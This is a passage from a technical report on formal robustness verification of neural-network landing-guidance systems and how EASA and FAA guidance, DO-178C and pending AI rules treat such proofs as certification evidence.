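Fog changes an image far more than any of these noise budgets allow. In a standard model of haze, the brightness the camera records is a fraction t of the object's brightness plus a fraction 1 − t of the haze's brightness. With 5 km visibility and a runway 1.2 km away, t is about 0.39. If the haze has a brightness of 180 grey levels, grass at 60 levels brightens to about 133 and white paint at 200 levels darkens to about 188, so the difference between them shrinks from 140 levels to 55.

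A tool could still analyse haze that follows a formula with a single unknown, t. The results on LARD support this approach. Robustness was provable for brightness shifts, which also have one unknown, at about ten times the size provable for independent noise. An engineer could divide the range of t into about a hundred pieces and try to prove robustness on each. The proof would cover only haze that follows the formula, and real fog is often uneven.

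Glare can turn part of the image completely white. If it hides a runway corner, the image may not contain enough information to locate that corner, so requiring an accurate position would be unreasonable. A more suitable property would require the system to report high uncertainty or withhold its guidance. None of the studies here verifies that behaviour.

Worn markings affect fewer pixels than a brightness shift, but each pixel can change a great deal. If paint has a brightness of 200 grey levels and bare asphalt has 90, each pixel in a marking could take any value from 90 to 200. Wear does not move the runway's true corners, so robustness to it is a legitimate property to verify. It is harder to verify than robustness to a brightness shift because paint wears unevenly, which leaves many unknowns.

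A small change of viewpoint also moves edges across pixels. The 2026 competition includes a benchmark of indoor images in which the camera moves by as little as 0.01 mm or turns by as little as 0.00025°. The best tools proved 93 of its 100 properties and disproved 6. An aircraft flying at 25 m/s covers 0.01 mm in 0.4 microseconds, so proofs for movements this small cannot cover the motion between one video frame and the next.

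Researchers can cover larger movements by using a second neural network to generate the images. In another competition benchmark, a generator produces the camera images for an aircraft steering itself along a taxiway. The tool varies only four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two values representing changes in the scene. Nine tools settled all 60 properties, proving 59 of them. However, the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. Santa Cruz and Shoukry criticise such learned camera models because developers test them only on samples. The pair's own hand-built model avoids this problem by including only the runway's edges.

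Local robustness proofs start from an image whose correct answer is known, so proofs around images of Reykjavík do not apply to a new runway at another airport. The FAA study also found much larger errors on runways absent from training. Ladner and colleagues' geometric method needs only the new runway's dimensions, and it can allow for uncertainty in them. If a runway listed as 30 m wide could be up to 32 m wide, the largest possible distance in the earlier example would rise from 1,053 m to 1,123 m. The estimated range would be wider but would still contain the true position.

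## How EASA and the FAA have treated robustness results as evidence, 2021 to 2026

EASA has asked for evidence of robustness since 2021, but neither of its two completed guidance papers sets a perturbation budget or an output tolerance. Manufacturers seeking approval for a landing network therefore have to choose and justify both. The rules and the industry standard that would give this guidance more force were still unfinished in autumn 2026.

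| Text | Issued | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 1 | December 2021 | Replaced by Issue 2 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Latest completed guidance |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | June 2026 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07, EASA's first proposed AI rules | November 2025 | Comments closed in March 2026; responses still pending in September |
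| Second proposal, for individual areas of aviation | Planned for 2026 | Still to come in September 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard | Draft for comment in August 2025 | Still a draft, due on 31 December 2026 |

### The 2021 guidance

EASA's first guidance covered Level 1 systems, which assist a person. It consists of numbered objectives, most followed by an "anticipated means of compliance", which is EASA's early view of what evidence might satisfy the objective. Objectives labelled LM cover training and checking the model, and those labelled IMP cover converting it to run on the aircraft's computer.

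In this first version, EASA put camera noise and bad weather under the same objective, LM-12, which covered the robustness of the trained model. The test cases for LM-12 were to include sensor noise, snow, fog, inputs at the limits of the ODD and "adversarial" cases. LM-11 mentioned the stability of the trained model, but the evidence EASA described for it concerned only changes to the training data, such as wrong labels.

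EASA called formal methods a "promising means of compliance" with LM-12, but added that they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". Objective IMP-08 extended the LM-12 tests to the inference model. Objective DM-11 called for an independent person to confirm that the model had reached its robustness guarantees, though EASA said it might ask for this only in more critical systems.

### The 2024 objectives

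Issue 2 added Level 2 systems, in which people and AI work as a team, and separated stability from robustness. These are its main objectives on the two subjects:

| Objective | What the applicant does | Evidence EASA describes |
|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | Fixes the measures of stability and robustness, and their acceptable levels, before training | Planning documents |
| LM-11 | Analyses the stability of the learning algorithm | Management of changes in training data, starting weights and settings |
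| LM-12 | Verifies the stability of the trained model over the whole ODD | Verification cases with disturbances such as sensor noise |
| LM-13 | Verifies the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions | Test cases with snow or fog, unfamiliar inputs and adversarial inputs |
| LM-16 | Confirms that the verification is complete | Checks of procedures, results and coverage |
| IMP-06 | Verifies that conversion has not harmed the model's properties | Specific methods, such as formal ones |
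| IMP-09 | Verifies the stability of the inference model | Same as LM-12 |
| IMP-10 | Verifies the inference model's robustness in adverse conditions | Test cases with snow or fog and unfamiliar inputs |

LM-12 also changed from the robustness objective in the 2021 issue to the stability objective in the 2024 issue, so a claim to satisfy LM-12 is ambiguous unless it names the issue. A proof that a predicted runway corner stays within tolerance under sensor noise would have supported the robustness objective in 2021 but now supports the stability objective.

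Issue 2 added a requirement to LM-02 to set acceptable levels of stability and robustness. Under the 2021 version, a developer could have trained a network first and chosen a convenient standard afterwards.

### Who sets the perturbation budget

None of these objectives contains a number. Under LM-02, EASA leaves the acceptable levels to the applicant because they "generally depend on the use case". That is reasonable, since the right tolerance may be in hours for a bearing but in pixels for a runway corner. But applicants are then tempted to choose whatever budget the available tool can prove.

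EASA limits that freedom with one condition, that the perturbation size should be "representative of the ODD". Camera noise makes this condition demanding. Suppose each of the 49,152 colour values in the landing system's runway crop has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 grey level. In an average frame, about 2,200 values shift by more than 2 levels, so a proof for δ = 2 covers almost no frames. To cover 99% of frames, δ has to be about 5.2. If the ODD includes dusk and the noise is three times as strong at dusk, δ has to be about 16.

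Cohen and colleagues' runway proofs use perturbation budgets of 0.1 to 0.2 grey levels. An applicant could not call these budgets representative of an ordinary camera unless heavy downscaling had already removed most of the noise.

### Covering the whole domain

LM-12 applies to "the whole AI/ML constituent ODD", and under LM-16 the applicant confirms that coverage. LM-16 is easier to satisfy for ordinary performance, because the evaluation only has to cover all pairs of ODD parameters. EASA's landing annex lists eight conditions, including altitude, distance and time of day. If the developers divide each into ten bands, about 120 well-chosen images could cover all 2,800 pairs of bands. Covering every combination of bands across all eight conditions would take 100 million images.

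EASA does not offer the pairs shortcut for stability, but it describes the evidence as "verification cases", which suggests a selection of images rather than every possible one. An applicant might therefore argue that local proofs at images spread across the ODD are enough. Issue 2 leaves unclear how many images that would take and how far apart they could be, which is probably the largest open question for anyone who wants to use image proofs as evidence.

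EASA's wording also leaves room for proofs under the stability objectives, LM-12 and IMP-09, where it asks for verification cases. In aviation software, verification includes reviews and analyses as well as tests. Under the robustness objectives, LM-13 and IMP-10, EASA asks for test cases instead.

EASA mentions formal methods under LM-13, the objective on adverse conditions, and not under LM-12. The sentence that mentions them is nearly identical to one from 2021, including the remark about local evaluations, although ForMuLA had appeared in between. EASA probably carried it over when it split the old objective in two. The MLEAP Consortium later recommended formal methods for LM-12 and statistical tests for LM-13. This suits the methods better because fog has no simple perturbation bound.

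Under LM-13, EASA also suggests that developers use optimisation methods such as mixed-integer programming to search for inputs that fool the network, then add those inputs to the training data and retrain. This may improve the network, but the earlier proofs don't cover the retrained version, so developers have to repeat them.

### Evidence that properties survive conversion

EASA most clearly supports formal methods for verifying the conversion of the trained model to the inference model. Under IMP-06, the applicant first lists the properties that conversion should preserve. EASA then states that specific verification methods, such as formal methods, are "expected to be necessary".

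The 2021 version, numbered IMP-04, had the same expectation but no measure of success. In Issue 2, IMP-01 has the applicant set "expected tolerances" in advance for the difference between the two models' outputs. That tolerance corresponds to η in the earlier rule that a proved movement of ε becomes at most ε + 2η after conversion. An applicant who proves ε = 0.10 pixels for a runway corner and needs at most 0.13 after conversion must keep η to 0.015 pixels or less.

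This expectation is not a firm requirement. In its introduction to the same stage, EASA also mentions analysing the implementation, or running the same test data through both models and getting the same results. The second option, new in Issue 2, is useful for checking average accuracy but cannot replace a robustness proof.

EASA's treatment of quantisation is also slightly unclear. Under LM-06, developers document pruning and quantisation and assess their effects as part of training. But Issue 2 added the choice of arithmetic, such as a fixed-point format, to the changes developers may make during implementation, provided they don't affect the model's behaviour. Converting a network to 8-bit integers could count as part of either training or implementation. The tolerance set under IMP-01 seems to determine which applies, so developers have a reason to set it carefully.

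If a team proves all its properties on the inference model running on the aircraft's computer, EASA does not require IMP-07, the analysis of differences between the training and aircraft platforms.

### What a proof could replace under existing software rules

Both EASA and the FAA accept DO-178C, a 2011 industry standard published in Europe as ED-12C, as a way to show that airborne software is fit for approval. The standard assigns software a level based on the most severe effect its failure could have, from Level A for catastrophic failures to Level E for failures with no safety effect. The "Hazardous" rating that EASA assumed for the landing system would normally lead to Level B.

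Developers who follow DO-178C write requirements, trace code to them, and test the code against them with normal and abnormal inputs. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that these tests exercised. At Level B, the tests must exercise both outcomes of every branch.

Structural coverage reveals little about a neural network. The code for a ReLU layer is a loop that multiplies and adds, then checks whether the result is positive. One image can trigger both outcomes of that check, so a few tests can achieve full coverage of a network with millions of weights, whatever their values. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the weakness of existing standards for AI to the change from requirements-based to data-based development.

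A supplement to DO-178C, called DO-333, lets developers replace some reviews, analyses and tests with formal proofs. The supplement was written for conventional software, but its conditions show what a proof about a network could replace:

| Activity under DO-178C | Can a proof replace it? | Equivalent for a landing network |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the code against a requirement | Yes, for the requirement proved | Tests with sensor noise around the images analysed |
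| Measurement of structural coverage | Partly, if other analyses find missing requirements and unintended code | No direct equivalent, since the behaviour is in the weights |
| Tests on the aircraft's computer | No, some must remain | Checks of running time, memory use and accuracy |

DO-333 requires the method to be sound, so CGDTest, the tool from the bearing benchmark that only searches for counterexamples, would not qualify. Developers also have to justify their assumptions. If they prove a property of the source code rather than of the program that runs on the aircraft, they must show that compilation preserves it. EASA expects something similar under IMP-06.

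Formal proofs could cover far more noise patterns than testing does. If a developer tests 1,000 runway crops with 200 random noise patterns each, the 200,000 test runs sample almost none of the possible patterns. A successful proof for each crop would cover every pattern within the noise limit. The developer would still need to test accuracy on different approaches and runways.

### Why the verification tool may need qualification

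If the developer cancels the 200,000 test runs and the solver wrongly reports one property as proved, no later test is likely to reveal the mistake. Regulators therefore ask for tool qualification, which is evidence that a tool does what the developer relies on it to do. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output.

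The amount of evidence required for a tool depends on the harm it could do if it were faulty. A compiler can insert an error into the aircraft's software, while a verification tool can only fail to detect one. A verification tool that only automates a check needs TQL-5, the lowest of the five qualification levels. The developer must write down what the tool has to do and show that it does so in the intended setting. If the developer also uses the tool's result to skip other activities, and the software is at Level A or B, the tool needs TQL-4, which requires more evidence about the tool's own design. A tool that proves robustness in place of noise tests might need either level, depending on what else the developer drops.

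Developers can reduce this burden by checking the tool's output independently. Some solvers can write out a proof as a list of steps that a much smaller program can check. For the two-input network with δ = 0.1, the proof that y never exceeds 0.1 needs only the formula y = 0.5 − 2x₂ and the limit x₂ ≥ 0.2, which a checker can confirm without relying on the solver's search. The developer could then qualify the small checker instead of the solver. Running a second solver also helps, unless the two share software or assumptions about rounding.

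EASA applies the same principle to tools that use AI. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation directors in Kuala Lumpur, EASA (2026) writes that such tools may need no qualification if someone "fully and independently" verifies their outputs. If an organisation relies on an unverified output in a safety-related activity, EASA expects qualification in proportion to the risk.

### EASA's proposed rules

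The concept papers are guidance. In Issue 2, EASA says the document contains usable objectives but not "definitive or detailed guidance", and warns that following them does not guarantee approval. EASA opened rulemaking task RMT.0742 to produce formal rules. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, set the aim of making AI safe to use in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act.

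The AI Act regulates AI across the whole economy, but most of its duties do not apply directly to aircraft. Article 108 changes the EU's main aviation law so that later aviation rules take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

EASA published the first proposal under the task, notice of proposed amendment (NPA) 2025-07, for public comment on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications, which are technical standards that the agency itself adopts. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that it sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. That scope would include an advisory landing system but not a system that lands an aircraft unsupervised.

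NPA 2025-07 is a general framework and does not by itself change aircraft certification rules. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to bring the framework into the rules for each area of aviation. When Ryan wrote in September 2026, EASA had not yet issued the second proposal, and its rulemaking system listed the first as awaiting responses to comments. EASA's conference paper from the same month lists NPA 2025-07 but no final decision.

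According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the pilots' association ECA considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. A robustness proof does not answer this objection, because it can show that a predicted runway corner moves by less than half a pixel without explaining why. The relevance analyses in MLEAP and the saliency maps in the FAA study come closer to what the pilots want, although they prove much less. Bounds around chosen images would probably not persuade pilots about images that nobody has analysed, although a manufacturer could argue that bounded behaviour matters more to safety than a readable explanation.

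EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 for ten weeks of comment. It adds AI based on explicit rules, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", in which a person may be remote or absent. EASA calls it the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

### The industry standard

EASA and the FAA accept some technical methods written by industry committees, such as DO-178C for conventional software. A joint committee of EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, and SAE International, an engineering organisation based in the United States, is preparing the equivalent for machine learning. EUROCAE numbers the standard ED-324, and SAE numbers it ARP6983.

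The committee dates from 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what a new standard would need to allow machine learning in safety-critical systems. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. In September 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told an FAA meeting that they aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, later gave a target of 31 December 2026 and still listed the standard as a draft. The target for the supporting information and worked examples is June 2027, so early users may have to apply the standard without them.

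Even if ED-324 were published, EASA would still need to recognise it separately, as it did for DO-178C through AMC 20-115D, before it became an accepted route to approval. The delay also matters to applicants because EASA wrote in Issue 2 that it would complete its means of compliance partly on the basis of this committee's work.

Training involves chance, but a trained network with fixed weights is a deterministic mathematical function, which makes formal verification possible. EUROCAE's description of the committee's work, which says AI systems have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", is therefore misleading for the networks discussed here. The remaining uncertainty comes from rounding on parallel processors and, more importantly, from which images the camera will see.

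### The FAA's overarching properties

The FAA has also supported research on a different kind of argument. Under a standard like DO-178C, an applicant completes a fixed list of activities. An approach called overarching properties asks instead for a reasoned case that the finished product has three qualities:

- **Intent:** the written description of what the system should do is correct and complete.
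- **Correctness:** the system does what that description requires in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the system that the description does not call for has no unacceptable effect.

FAA-sponsored research has applied the approach to a function that judges an aircraft's alignment with the runway. To see where a robustness proof would fit, suppose a network reports the aircraft's sideways angle from the runway's extended centreline, and the written requirement is an error of at most 0.5° within 3 km of the runway.

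The case for intent has to show that 0.5° is good enough. At 1,200 m that angle is about 10 m sideways, less than half the width of a 30 m runway. At 3 km it is about 26 m, which may be acceptable because the pilot still has time to correct. The case also has to cover anything the requirement omits, such as what the system should report when two parallel runways are in view.

A robustness proof can support the case that a network is correct. If the network's error on a test image is 0.2°, a tool needs to show that noise moves the output by at most 0.3° to keep the total error within 0.5°. A noise proof does not cover conditions such as glare, so flight tests and statistical results would have to cover those.

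Innocuity is the hardest of the three to show for a neural network, because nobody can identify which weights serve no requirement. A proof helps more than a test, since a bound on the output over a region also limits any unintended behaviour inside that region, but the proof gives no assurance outside it.

Under this approach, an applicant can present a proof wherever it supports the argument, without having to find a numbered objective that mentions proofs. However, the regulator has to judge each argument individually, and applicants may not know in advance whether a given piece of evidence will be enough. EASA's list is more predictable, but it gives applicants less help in connecting a proof about one image to the safety of a landing.

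The approach would also have exposed the missing requirements for Daedalean's landing system. Before anyone considered the system's network, an argument for it would have failed to establish intent.

The FAA is still examining how to verify such systems. Its research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) covers work done from 2021 to 2024 and evaluates existing verification methods. According to the report's summary, it is still uncertain how to certify AI in aircraft "confidently".

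### Deliberate attacks

In 2024 the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body for US manufacturers, objected that standards work on machine learning had left out deliberate attacks. A landing system that handles random noise well may still be easy to fool on purpose. An attacker can search for a pattern that random noise would almost never produce and repeat it in every frame, so a filter that removes isolated errors gives little protection.

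Both issues of EASA's guidance call for adversarial test cases on the trained model. The 2021 issue also called for them on the inference model, but the 2024 text of IMP-10 no longer lists them. This leaves a gap, because an attack that exploits rounding in the aircraft's computer would only work on the inference model. EASA also defines adversarial cases broadly, as cases outside the requirements that may affect the expected behaviour, so a test can meet the definition without imitating an attacker. Issue 2 has a separate section on information security for machine learning, with its own objectives.

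EUROCAE now lists a report on information security in AI systems, separate from ED-324 and also due on 31 December 2026. The report was still a draft in autumn 2026. It can describe the threats, but it does not have the authority of a standard. The AI Act may have more effect, because its requirements for high-risk systems explicitly mention inputs designed to make a model fail. EASA is writing its new rules in response to that part of the Act.

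Existing aviation security rules deal mainly with unauthorised electronic access to aircraft systems. They would apply to someone who alters image data on its way to the neural network, but they fit less well when someone paints a pattern on the ground near a runway, which requires no access to the aircraft.

An intruder who controls the image data has no reason to stay within 2 grey levels, because no person inspects the frames before the network does. A proof limited to such small changes would protect against only the subtlest version of this attack, and securing the data connection would be more effective. An attacker who paints a pattern changes a small area by a large amount, which is closer to the streaks in MLEAP's crater experiment. To cover a patch of 20 × 20 pixels anywhere in a 128 × 128 crop, a tool would have to prove robustness at each of 11,881 positions. If each proof took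 half an hour, as Saimple's analyses of the inspection network did, one crop would take about 248 days on a single computer.

### Whether any landing network has been certified

No regulator appears to have certified a neural network for landing guidance. In its September 2026 paper, EASA describes assistance to aircrew as one of the areas where AI is "already being explored", and the paper's list of recent work contains guidance, proposals and research but no approved product. Daedalean's prototype flew on an experimental aircraft. Existing certified automatic landing systems get the aircraft's position from radio beams or satellites.

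A manufacturer could certify a landing network before EASA's rulemaking task RMT.0742 ends. EASA can set conditions for a single project in a document called a certification review item, and Issue 2 states that the agency may refer to the concept paper in such documents. Because a certification review item may contain commercial secrets, outsiders might learn about an approval without seeing the evidence behind it.

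None of the studies can serve as a precedent. The 2021 report by EASA and Daedalean creates no expectation that EASA will approve a system built the same way. The report on the Florida flights does not represent FAA policy, and the MLEAP report gives the views of its authors. An applicant can reuse the studies' methods but still has to persuade the regulator that they are adequate for its own system.

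A first approval may also be narrow. In its section on reusing models, EASA notes that a function approved for one airport may need a new approval for another. The much larger errors on unfamiliar runways in the FAA study are a good reason to apply this to landing networks. An approval limited to named runways would also suit local proofs, because the developer could collect and label images of every runway on the list.
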